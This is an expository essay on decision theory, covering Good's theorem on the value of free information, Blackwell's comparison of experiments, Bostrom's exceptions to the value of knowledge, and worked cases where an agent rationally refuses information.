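# When Knowledge and Intelligence Are Not Worth Having: Costs, Ignorance and Reliance on Experts

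## What does it mean for an agent to be better off knowing less?

Most people who drive a car don't know how its gearbox works. When it breaks, they pay a mechanic to fix it without learning how it works. They could learn by spending a few weeks of evenings with a manual, but hardly anyone would advise that. Staying ignorant in this case is so ordinary that it hardly seems like a choice, but it is in tension with the general advice that people decide better when they know more.

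Decision theorists, who study how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, have asked when that advice holds, as have economists, game theorists and psychologists. Hardly anyone defends ignorance in general, but *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), describes many cases in which people deliberately preserve it, for example to keep juries impartial, hide the identity of reviewers and voters, measure the placebo effect in medicine, or maintain the suspense in a novel. Bostrom calls these commonly accepted exceptions to a rule that favours knowledge. Explaining what makes something an exception is harder, and requires a few definitions.

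### Agents, goals and expected utility

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal, a firm or an AI system. Something has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it as a means to something else. A bus ticket has only instrumental value for nearly everyone. Knowledge can have both kinds of value. An astronomer may want to know the age of a star even with no plans to use the answer.

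Agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, so they need a way of weighing possibilities. A credence is how probable an agent takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good that outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, given the act] × [utility of the outcome]

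The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps her dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

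Suppose the woman in the example can also check a perfect weather forecast. On the 60% of days when it predicts rain, she takes the umbrella and gets 5. On the other 40%, she leaves it and gets 10. Before she checks the forecast, her expected utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, which is 2 more than it would be without the forecast. This difference is the value of information, which is the expected utility of deciding after learning something minus the expected utility of deciding without learning it.

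Whether an agent is "better off" in this sense depends on her own goals and on what she can expect before she learns anything. Her goals need not be selfish: as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person may prefer giving to charity over a lavish dinner, and the theory allows this. To see why the comparison looks forward, suppose the forecaster is right only 90% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. The walker who follows the forecast has an expected utility of 6.5, still well above 5. But on 6% of her walks she will leave the umbrella at home because of the forecast and get soaked, when she would otherwise have stayed dry. On those days she may well wish she had never looked, but that gives her no reason to stop consulting the forecast.

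### Knowledge and intelligence

Knowledge here means an agent's true beliefs. Intelligence is the capacity to work things out; Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes it as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Two chess players know the same facts about a position because both can see the whole board and know the rules, and the stronger player wins by working out more of what follows from those facts. In a detective story, even the cleverest reader can be stuck for lack of knowledge until the author supplies another clue.

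An agent can acquire knowledge or intelligence, borrow it from others, or do without. With knowledge, it can commission a survey, ask a neighbour whenever the need arises, or leave a letter unopened. With intelligence, it can pay for training, hand a tax return to an accountant, or settle a matter by tossing a coin. The line between owning and borrowing is not sharp. *Smart policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2011) defines cognitive enhancement as the amplification of the mind's core capacities by improving internal or external information-processing systems, and on that definition a notebook or a calculator can count.

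In an essay on how to define deliberate ignorance, Kornhauser points out that "ignorance" can mean having no belief about a matter, having an unjustified belief, disregarding a fact, or using a "fact" one knows to be false. Arguments about the value of information mostly concern an agent who has yet to find something out, but a juror who obeys the judge and disregards a piece of testimony still knows what the witness said. Kornhauser adds that the decision to stay ignorant may be indirect, a decision to know one thing rather than another. Most drivers who never learn about gearboxes probably spent their time on other things without ever deciding against learning about them.

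### Bostrom's list of exceptions

*The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about advanced AI, gives the list of exceptions as a qualification to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. A machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand and one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would both do better by surviving and acquiring resources. Bostrom includes cognitive enhancement among these shared means because improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, making it more likely to achieve its final goals, whatever they are. For similar reasons, he expects agents to value many kinds of information.

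The argument establishes a tendency, and Bostrom immediately describes its exceptions. An agent that does not value understanding for its own sake has no reason to seek knowledge that will never affect its decisions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence or knowledge of its own, and may be indifferent to having them. Learning also takes time and effort, and what an agent has learned takes up storage and processing, so it may prefer to know less and be less clever. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after settling on a rock. An agent may also have final goals that involve being ignorant of certain facts.

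The last group of exceptions concerns other agents, and Bostrom carries it over from an earlier part of the paper, on why an agent might deliberately change its own goals. There he observes that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners cannot trust it to keep its side of the bargain, so it can gain by changing itself in a way that they can verify. An agent can gain from ignorance for similar reasons. Not knowing something can serve as a commitment, a step that visibly removes some of the agent's later options so as to change what others do. It can also serve as a signal when others draw conclusions about an agent from what it knows. And others may simply have preferences about what the agent knows, and treat it accordingly. Bostrom's earlier catalogue gives an example of this. After Stalin's wife died in 1932, officials attributed her apparent suicide to appendicitis, and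 the people who knew the real cause were in danger because they knew it.

Bostrom thinks each of these reasons often applies to human beings. Much information is irrelevant to people's goals, they can often rely on the skill of others, learning takes time and effort, and they may value some kinds of ignorance in themselves. He adds that commitments, signals and other people's preferences about what one knows often matter to people more than a simple gain in knowledge. These are plausible observations about ordinary life, but he offers no measurements, so it is unclear how much of human ignorance each reason accounts for.

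His most developed example concerns incoherent beliefs, meaning credences that break the rules of probability. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. These add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays 10 if it rains, at a price of 5.50. Given her credence, she values the ticket at 6, so she buys it. He then offers a ticket that pays 10 if it does not rain, also at 5.50, and she buys it for the same reason. She has spent 11 and will collect 10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and many have used it to argue that a rational agent must keep its credences coherent.

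Bostrom draws a more limited conclusion. The argument describes a danger from savvy bookmakers, and a person who does not expect to meet one, or who has a policy of never betting, does not stand to lose much from some incoherence. She may even gain, since she avoids the effort of checking her beliefs against each other, and the incoherent beliefs may have some social use. One can object that ordinary life is full of decisions that are effectively bets. Leaving the umbrella at home is a gamble on the weather, and incoherent credences can lead someone to take that gamble on the wrong day. But these losses are occasional and often small, whereas the bookmaker's customer is certain to lose. The objection therefore narrows Bostrom's point without refuting it. There is some reason to make one's beliefs coherent, and whether it outweighs the effort depends on which decisions lie ahead.

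### Worthless, too costly, or harmful

Bostrom gives his exceptions more or less as a list. They are easier to organize by asking what the agent would do if offered the knowledge with no effort needed to acquire, store or use it. There are three possible answers.

If the agent is offered worthless knowledge for free, it is indifferent. If the knowledge was too costly, the agent accepts the free offer, because it objected only to the price. If the knowledge is harmful, the agent refuses it even for free and would pay something to avoid it. The umbrella example can be adapted to each of Bostrom's exceptions. The numbers below are the walker's expected utility without the perfect forecast and with it.

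| Exception | Version of the umbrella example | Without | With | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useless knowledge | The forecast is for a town she will not visit | 5 | 5 | Worthless |
| Reliable expert advice | A friend who knows the weather always tells her what to carry | 7 | 7 | Worthless |
| Costs of acquisition, storage and processing | Getting hold of the forecast takes effort that she counts as a loss of 3 | 5 | 4 | Too costly |
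| Final goals that involve ignorance | She hates knowing in advance how a day will turn out, and counts it as a loss of 3 | 5 | 4 | Harmful |
| Commitment, signalling and others' preferences | A companion will carry a big umbrella for both of them, but only if she has not seen the forecast | 10 | 7 | Harmful |

The third and fourth rows have the same numbers but are different kinds of case. In both, the walker ends up 1 worse off with the forecast. But if a neighbour calls the forecast over the fence, the walker who minded the effort gets a forecast worth 2 without the effort, while the walker who hates knowing loses the ignorance she wanted to keep. She would have given up as much as 1 unit of utility to stop the neighbour from speaking, and the walker with the obliging companion would have given up as much as 3.

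Knowing why someone turns down a medical test helps predict what would change their decision. They may think the test would change nothing, find it too expensive, or dread the result, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. If the clinic drops the fee and makes the appointment effortless, the person put off by the expense should come in, the person who thinks the test would change nothing may or may not, and the person who dreads the result will stay away.

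Some cases don't fit neatly into one category of the table. Expert advice makes an agent's own knowledge entirely worthless only when the adviser is as good as the knowledge would be. If the friend is right 90% of the time, following her advice gives the walker 6.5, and the walker's own perfect forecast would still add 0.5. The forecast is then no longer worthless, but it may be too costly, depending on whether getting it costs more than 0.5. In practice, even worthless knowledge nearly always takes some time or money to acquire, if only a minute of reading, so agents who would otherwise be indifferent mostly decline it. Signalling can also be a reason to learn, since people learn things to impress others. It is a reason for ignorance only where others reward the lack of knowledge or penalise having it.

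The same division applies to intelligence. Skill at long division is worth little to someone who always has a calculator, and a talent for chess may not be worth the years of practice. A harmful ability is harder to picture, but an employee who is good at fixing the printer may find that it has become her job, and she might wish she had hidden the talent or never had it.

Harmful knowledge is more puzzling than knowledge that is useless or not worth what it takes to get, because an agent who can disregard what it learns would seem to have nothing to lose by accepting free, true information. A well-known theorem proves this for an ideal agent deciding alone. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the value of information is never negative in the standard formal models, but he names two of their assumptions that often fail in the real world. The models assume that knowledge has no final value,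 and that agents are not transparent to one another, so nobody else can see what an agent knows and respond to it.

The two assumptions match the two harmful rows of the table. The walker who hates to know assigns negative final value to knowing. The walker with the companion is transparent, and she loses the shared umbrella because the companion can tell that she has looked. Checking the forecast in secret would do her no harm. Bostrom presents these as examples and does not claim that the models can fail only in these ways. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent who is unsure how she will revise her credences after learning something can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information, even if she doesn't mind knowing and nobody else can tell that she knows.

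## Why can free information not hurt an ideal lone decision-maker?

Philosophers usually credit the theorem to the British statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Good was answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier, which Torsell (2024) retells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse named Eclipse, along with many other facts that bear on the race. Eclipse has one probability of winning given the jockey alone, and another given everything she knows. If a probability only measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, both probabilities are correct. Why, then, should she bet using the one based on more evidence?

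In this debate, free information is true information that costs nothing to get or use and changes only the agent's credences. Good proved that an agent who maximizes expected utility can expect to do at least as well by taking in free information before choosing as by choosing at once. He applied this result to Ayer's question by treating a look through one's own records as another free observation.

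### The proof, with two horses

Neth illustrates the theorem with a race between horse A and horse B. A bettor can back either horse, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can choose not to bet. She thinks the horses are equally likely to win. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility, a bet on either horse has expected utility 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.50, so she doesn't bet.

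Now suppose she can first hear an accurate weather report for the day of the race. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and horse B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. If the report is for rain, a bet on A has expected utility 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 0.25, and she should take it. If it is for sunshine, she should bet on B, which then has the same expected utility.

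| Act | After a report of rain | After a report of sunshine | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on A | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| Bet on B | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She expects to gain $0.25 whichever report she hears, compared with nothing if she hears none. She should therefore pay up to $0.25 for a report.

Good's proof works for every table of this kind, however many acts and possible findings it has. It relies on conditionalization, the rule that an agent's new credence after learning E equals her old credence given E. The bettor's present credence in A is 1/2, the average of the 3/4 she would have after a report of rain and the 1/4 she would have after a report of sunshine. For the same reason, the expected utility of any act now is the average of its expected utilities after each finding, weighted by the findings' probabilities. The last column of the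 table contains these averages.

An agent who decides now has to pick one row and accept its average. The best she can do is

Deciding now = maximum over acts of {sum over findings of [probability of the finding] × [expected utility of the act, given the finding]}

An agent who learns first can pick a different row in each column, so she gets

Learning first = sum over findings of [probability of the finding] × {maximum over acts of [expected utility of the act, given the finding]}

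The two formulas differ only in the order of the operations. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes deciding now as the maximum of a weighted average and learning first as the average of the maxima. The average of the maxima is never smaller. Take the row the agent would pick if she decided now. In each column, the best entry is at least as large as the entry in that row, because that row is one of the candidates. So the average of the best entries is at least as large as the average of the row, which is what she gets by deciding now.

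Ahmed and Salow give an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government wants to maximize its citizens' total after-tax income and can choose from several tax regimes. If it picks the best regime for each state separately, the total will be at least as high as under any single nationwide regime, because no state will do worse than under the nationwide one. The states correspond to the possible findings, and the regimes to the acts.

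Learning first is strictly better unless one act is best after every possible finding. In the race, no row has the best entry in both columns, so the report has positive value. Information can change what the agent does and still be worth nothing, because she gains nothing by switching between two acts that tie for best after some finding.

### What the guarantee covers

Good's theorem is about expectation, so he claimed only that the bettor cannot foresee being worse off for listening. She may still sometimes regret it, like the walker who got soaked after trusting a forecast that was usually right. The weather report in Neth's example is never wrong, yet if she follows it, she will still lose $2 one time in four.

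The theorem also relies on the bettor's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If horse A in fact wins only half of its races in the rain, a bettor who believes the figure is 3/4 will lose an average of $0.50 on each rainy race where she follows the report. The theorem shows only that listening to the report was the right choice given her beliefs.

The source does not have to be trustworthy, however, as long as the decision-maker has some opinion about how reliable it is. Ahmed and Salow imagine a bettor who can win or lose $1 on a horse called Red Rum, and who can first listen to a free tip. She learns whether the tipster predicted a win or a loss, and what she learns is true even if his prediction is false. Suppose she thinks Red Rum is equally likely to win or lose, and that the tipster is wrong four times in five, whichever way the race goes. She should then bet on Red Rum only when he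 predicts a loss. He does so half the time, and the bet then has expected utility 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60, so listening to him is worth $0.30.

Relevant information has no value if it could not change what the decision-maker does. In Neth's race, a bet breaks even when the bettor's credence in her horse is 2/3. A weaker weather report that raised her credence in one horse only to 3/5 would change her beliefs, but she would not bet whatever it predicted, so its value would be zero. The table shows how the value grows as the report predicts the winner more reliably.

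| Credence in the favoured horse after the report | Best act | Value of the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | Stay out | $0 |
| 3/5 | Stay out | $0 |
| 3/4 | Bet | $0.25 |
| 9/10 | Bet | $0.70 |
| 1 | Bet | $1.00 |

A graph can show this, with the bettor's credence in horse A on the horizontal axis and the expected utility of her best act on the vertical axis. The curve is a valley with a flat floor at 0 between credences of 1/3 and 2/3, and slopes that climb to 1 at either end. Learning may move her credence left or right, but the possible moves average out to zero. Since the curve never bends downwards, the average height of the points where she might end up is at least her present height. If those points all lie on the flat floor, she gains nothing.

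Skyrms draws a curve of this kind in *The Value of Knowledge*, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s. Ramsey's curve has no flat stretches, because he assumed that the agent could adjust her act by small degrees, as when choosing how much to invest. Any change in her credence then shifts the best act slightly, so every relevant fact has some value. Flat stretches appear when the agent has only a few options, as is often the case in practice. For example, a patient deciding whether to have an operation may gain nothing from a second scan that moves her credence only a little.

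The result holds even if the agent doesn't become certain of anything. A glimpse of a horse in poor light, for example, may leave the bettor somewhat more confident that it is lame. Graves (1989) extended the theorem to experiences like this, and Skyrms extended it further, requiring only that the agent trust, in advance, the credences she will end up with. If she supposes that her credence in some claim will be 0.7, then on that supposition her present credence in it must also be 0.7. Her present credences are then the average of her possible future ones, as the argument from the graph requires.

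### Earlier versions

Good did not claim much originality, and several people had reached versions of the result before him. Torsell traces the question back to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who discussed it in a 1911 dissertation, and to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called it "highly perplexing" in 1921. Ramsey answered Keynes in two manuscript pages that he never published. A journal printed them sixty years after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

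Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who had just spent a year in Cambridge, was the first of this group to publish an answer, in *Why Do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?* (1931). Her example is a card drawn from a full pack and lying face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, but a closer look reveals a mark on the back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards. To explain why 1/5 is the better guide, she considered a long series of bets and gave two arguments. If the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, the bettor will in fact win at least as much with more information as with less. Without that assumption, the sum of the bettor's expected gains, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, is still at least as large. The second argument is close to Good's, a connection that Torsell says philosophers had overlooked.

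The statistician Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in the first edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which has a section on the value of observation. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer discussed the value of a sample in a 1961 book on applied decision theory, and Good acknowledged their influence. Good also cited a 1965 textbook by Dennis Lindley that stated part of the proof.

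### Comparing two sources

Good's theorem compares having a source of information with having none. An agent often has to choose between two sources, and the statistician David Blackwell asked when one is better than the other for every decision. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called these sources experiments, a term later writers also use for anything that produces signals whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. Weather reports and medical tests are both experiments in this sense.

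Suppose a friend hears the weather report and passes it on to the bettor, but reverses it one time in ten. When the friend tells her to expect rain, her credence in horse A should be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. A bet on A then has expected utility 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so the friend's version is worth $0.10, compared with $0.25 for the original. The friend's version is a garbling of the report, meaning that someone who had the report could produce the friend's version by adding random errors, without knowing anything more about the race.

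Blackwell's theorem is that one experiment is at least as valuable as another to every expected-utility maximizer, in every decision, exactly when the other is a garbling of it. One direction is easy to see, because an agent who has the original can always garble it herself and act on the result, so she can do at least as well as someone who has only the garbled version. Good's theorem is the extreme case, since she can also ignore the report entirely. The harder direction is that if no garbling turns one experiment into another, the second is more valuable in some decision.

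In 1951 Blackwell could prove this harder half only for cases with two possible states of the world. The statisticians Sherman and Stein then proved it for all experiments with a finite number of outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. *On Experiments* (2025) contains a streamlined version of the argument.

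In many pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other, and then neither is better for every decision. Suppose a stable hand knows the winner on 40% of race days and tells the bettor, and on other days says he doesn't know. If a wrong bet loses $2, his help is worth $0.40, since she wins $1 whenever he knows and stays out otherwise, while the weather report is worth $0.25. If a wrong bet loses only $1, his help is still worth $0.40, but the report is now worth 3/4 − 1/4 = $0.50, so which source is better depends on the stakes. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the ordering by how far each source spreads out the agent's later credences. The friend's version of the weather report moves the bettor to 0.30 or 0.70, and the report itself moves her further, to 0.25 or 0.75. The stable hand moves her all the way to 0 or 1 on some days and not at all on others,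 so neither he nor the report always moves her further.

Because Blackwell's test is so strict, some economists have looked for rankings that can compare more pairs of experiments. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two and applies them to choices between two actions, among other problems. Unlike Blackwell's ranking, they don't guarantee that the higher-ranked experiment is at least as useful for every possible decision.

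### What the theorem assumes

The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes the value of free information as Bayesian lore, along with the stock reply that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. Some of them do. But the proof also depends on how the agent thinks and how the world responds to her, so it can fail even when learning is free in the ordinary sense. The proof requires five conditions.

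1. **The information has no cost.** Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs. Good's theorem gives nobody a reason to read everything on a subject before writing about it.

2. **Knowing and not knowing have no final value for the agent.** Each outcome must be exactly as good for her after she learns as it was before. Schwarz's counterexample is a reader who could look up the villain of a crime novel before deciding whether to read it. The answer would spoil the book, so one of her options would get worse.

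3. **The agent is certain that she will update well.** She must be sure that she will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the best act. Skyrms illustrates the failures with a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he finds out, and with a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst act. The agent must also be able to tell which finding she has received, which Ahmed and Salow doubt is always possible when perception is inexact. And she must be deciding for herself. Neth notes that the argument does not carry over to the question of whether someone else should learn more before choosing.

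4. **The agent maximizes expected utility and has precise credences.** Her credences must be single numbers, and she must weigh outcomes by them and by nothing else. Some relaxation is possible. Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell’s Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, show that Blackwell's ranking also holds for a wide class of agents who dislike not knowing the probabilities, provided they can commit in advance to a plan for every signal.

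5. **The world and other agents do not react to the looking.** Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Asked at the end whether he is sure it is dry, he answers that he lit it a while ago to check. Other people can react as well. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that their responses can leave people worse off when information arrives.

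## When should a lone agent refuse free information?

Savage thought it almost obvious that free information cannot hurt, because a person who makes an observation can ignore it. Martin Osborne gives the same reason in a 2003 textbook on game theory, and concludes that extra information can harm a player in a game but not someone who decides alone. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler calls this the received view and argues that it is wrong.

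Being free to ignore a finding protects an agent only if she will ignore it when she should. She may have good reason to expect she won't, because she might overreact to what she learns or because her preferences will have changed by then. Some theories of rational choice would also require her to act on the finding in a way she disapproves of beforehand. Looking can itself do harm if someone has predicted that she would look and acted on that prediction.

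### Doubting one's own later reasoning

Good's proof requires an agent to be certain that she will reason perfectly well tomorrow. She can reason perfectly well today without that certainty, which Neth finds hard to defend. Whether she will conditionalize is a fact about her brain, which a stroke or a drug could change. Psychologists have also documented errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is due for tails after it lands heads. Someone who knows of these findings should suspect that they apply to her too. If she gave error a probability of zero, conditionalizing could never raise it, even if she learned that she had just swallowed a drug that impairs reasoning.

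Neth imagines that Ann can bet on the second of two coin flips and can see the first flip before she chooses. In a simple version, she knows the coin is fair, and a bet on either side wins $1 or loses $2, so she should not bet whatever the first flip shows. But suppose she thinks that if she sees the first flip, there is a probability e that she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and make a bet that loses $0.50 on average. Seeing the flip then lowers her expected winnings by e/2 dollars, so she should decline to see it.

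This is a weak case for ignorance, because the flip could never have helped her. In a second version, the flip can help. Ann does not know whether the coin is biased, and she thinks that whichever side comes up first has a 2/3 chance of coming up again. She can stay out, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or make a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first flip, she gives each side a probability of 1/2, so she can do no better than stay out. The table gives the expected value of each option after she sees the first flip, at the credence she should then have and at an inflated one.

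| Bet on the side that came up first | At a credence of 2/3 | At a credence of 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out | $0 | $0 |
| Small bet | $0.33 | $0.90 |
| Large bet | −$2.00 | $1.40 |

If Ann conditionalizes, she makes the small bet and expects to gain $0.33. If she overweights the evidence, she makes the large bet, which by her present credences loses $2 on average. (Neth sets the inflated credence at 0.9, but there the two bets tie at $0.80, so it has to be slightly higher for her to prefer the large one.) With e now standing for the probability that she overweights the evidence,

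Value of seeing the flip = (1/3)(1 − e) − 2e

This is positive when e is below 1/7, or about 14%. If e is 5%, the flip is worth $0.22 to her, but if e is 25%, it is worth −$0.25 and she should refuse to see it.

Ann can have reason to avoid information even if she never commits the gambler's fallacy or becomes overconfident. She only has to think that she might, so the examples are not limited to people who actually make these irrational mistakes. Neth compares her to a runner who plans to finish a 10K race while admitting that she may not reach the end.

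Neth also proves that for any agent who gives some positive probability, however small, to not conditionalizing, there is a decision in which she should refuse free information. The proof assumes that her errors are not systematically connected with which act is best, which excludes a clairvoyant who profits from breaking the rule. On the same assumption, doubts about her reasoning can never make information more valuable.

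A slight doubt about one's own reaction justifies refusing information only when the mistake would cause a large loss. The general result sounds more drastic because its proof picks bets to suit the error. If Ann could remove the large bet from her options, she would make the small bet whether or not she overreacted, and seeing the flip would be worth $0.33 even if she were sure to overreact. Someone who distrusts her own reaction to news can therefore limit what she is able to do about it instead of avoiding the news.

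Blind grading fits the analysis well. A teacher who sees George's name on an essay may remember that his last one earned an A. That is evidence about the new essay, though weak, so by Good's theorem she should look at the name. Neth suggests that she should cover it if she expects to give the old grade too much weight. The essay is much better evidence of its own quality than the name is, so seeing the name would help her only a little even if she weighed it correctly. A small risk of bias is enough to outweigh that benefit, so she can have good reason to cover the name simply because she can't rule out bias.

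Some refusals of medical tests may have the same explanation. Suppose a marker in a patient's blood has risen since her last test but is still in the normal range. She may mistake random fluctuation for a worrying trend and ask for further tests she doesn't need. Neth adds that patients may fear their doctors' inferences, but that is doubt about someone else's reasoning, which Good's theorem doesn't cover. Neth extends the account to investors who avoid checking their shares every day, and to people who avoid social media feeds because companies select even the accurate items to influence them.

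People also refuse tests because they mistrust doctors or fear bad news, and Neth admits having no conclusive argument that self-doubt is the right explanation. But a patient who fears overreacting, unlike one who dreads the result, should accept a test if she and her doctor can agree beforehand on how to respond to each result.

### A later self with different priorities

An agent may distrust her later priorities even if she completely trusts her later reasoning. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti modelled this problem in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000). Their agent has inconsistent time preferences, meaning that she gives extra weight to the present, so her ranking of two future events can change when the earlier one arrives. She repeatedly decides whether to consume something pleasant that may harm her later. She doesn't know how great the danger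 is, but she could find out more for free. Because she cannot bind her later selves to a plan, Carrillo and Mariotti treat her successive selves as players in a game.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how ignorance can help. Suppose a woman might start smoking next week. Smoking would give her 10 units of pleasure immediately, and might cause an illness many years later that would do her 40 units of harm. She values everything after the present moment at half its full value.

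Today, the pleasure and the illness both lie in the future, so she halves both. She wants to smoke next week only if 10 is more than 40 times the risk of illness, which means a risk below 1/4. Next week, the pleasure will be immediate and she will halve only the illness, so she will smoke if the risk is below 1/2. If she believes the risk is between 1/4 and 1/2, she will smoke next week even though she now wants not to.

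Suppose her risk is either 0.4 or 0.8, and she thinks these equally likely. Her credence that smoking would make her ill is 0.6, which is high enough to keep her from smoking. A free genetic test would reveal which risk she has. If it is 0.8, she won't smoke, so the test changes nothing. If it is 0.4, she will smoke, which by her present standards is worth 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −6. The test is worth 0.5 × −6 = −3 to her today (leaving out the halving, which applies equally to everything in the comparison), so she should refuse it.

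Good news does not always have this effect. If the two possible risks were 0.2 and 1, the better result would again lead her to smoke, but she would approve of that today, because 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. The test would then be worth 1. It does harm only when the good news would lead her to smoke even though, by her present standards, she still should not.

In Carrillo and Mariotti's full model, the agent can gather evidence for as long as she likes, and she may choose to stop before she knows the answer. They found that stopping early can be better for all of her successive selves than learning everything, because each self wants to restrain the later ones.

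The woman would have no reason to refuse the test if she could bind herself today to smoke only at a risk below 1/4. The test would then be worth 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. A defender of Good's theorem can say that it still holds for any single agent, and that she is really two agents with different goals. That is a fair description, but she still has to decide whether to take the test. It is less clear why today's priorities should settle the matter. Next week, with a risk of 0.4, she would value smoking at 10 − 8 = 2 and would be glad to have taken the test. Calling her refusal wise means favoring her long-term plan, as most people would with smoking, but the argument doesn't prove that they are right.

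### Giving extra weight to the worst outcome

In standard expected utility theory, the only way to be averse to risk is to value each additional dollar less than the last. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this is too restrictive and defends a theory that lets a rational agent give extra weight to an act's worst outcomes (*Risk and Rationality*, 2013). In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) show that such an agent will sometimes avoid free information.

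Buchak's calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted according to the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility theory uses the probability itself as the weight. Buchak first applies a function r, the agent's risk profile. For an act with two outcomes,

Risk-weighted expected utility = [utility of the worse outcome] + r(probability of the better outcome) × [difference in utility between them]

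A standard example of a cautious risk profile is r(x) = x². Suppose an agent has this profile and values each dollar at one unit of utility. She values a coin flip for $10 or nothing at 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.50, so she would much rather have $5 for certain.

Campbell-Moore and Salow apply the theory to a choice between two lotteries in which the agent holds one of a hundred tickets. The last two columns show the calculated values.

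| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 1,090 | 990.10 |

The figure of 990.10 is the sum of 0.99² × 1,000, for the chance of getting at least $1,000, and 0.10² × 1,000, for the chance of getting a further $1,000. The agent therefore picks the safe lottery.

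Suppose that, before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000 and her choice doesn't matter. If it is, the risky lottery gives her a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which is worth (10/11)² × $2,000, or about $1,653, to her, so she will take it. So hearing the answer has the same consequences as choosing the risky lottery now. She values the risky lottery at $990.10 and the safe one at $1,000, so she would pay up to $9.90 not to hear the answer. An expected-utility maximizer would take the risky lottery with or without the answer, and would pay nothing to hear it or to avoid it.

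The agent is guarding against the possibility that she holds ticket 1. If she does, learning that her ticket is among the first eleven will cost her $1,000. Relevant evidence nearly always carries this kind of risk, because it can lead an agent to switch to an act that turns out worse. The chance of a better choice always makes up for the risk if the agent maximizes expected utility, but it may not if she gives the worst case extra weight.

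Many people have preferences of this sort. Suppose tickets 12–100 pay nothing in either lottery. The agent then values $1,000 on tickets 1–11 at 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.10, and $2,000 on ten of those tickets at 0.10² × 2,000 = 20, so she now takes the riskier lottery. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to this pattern in 1953. Expected utility theory rules it out through the sure-thing principle, which requires an agent to disregard tickets that pay the same whichever option she picks. As Campbell-Moore and Salow report, Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that no theory that allows violations of this principle can always recommend looking.

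Wakker's result assumes that the agent will choose again after she learns the information, and that she predicts this choice correctly. The philosopher Edward McClennen instead defended the resolute chooser, who makes a plan and keeps to it. She could learn that her ticket is one of the first eleven and still take the safe lottery. Free information could not hurt her, but Campbell-Moore and Salow call this a somewhat trivial way of defending the duty to look. Keeping to the plan also leaves her with a lottery worth 1,000 to her when she could have one worth 1,653.

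Buchak has suggested that even if such an agent may avoid evidence for practical reasons, she might still have a duty to gather it as someone who cares about the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this duty. If she may give extra weight to the worst case when pursuing money, she may do the same when pursuing accurate credences. New evidence can mislead, and a sufficiently cautious inquirer will sometimes rather keep the accuracy she has than risk losing some of it.

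### When learning makes credences less precise

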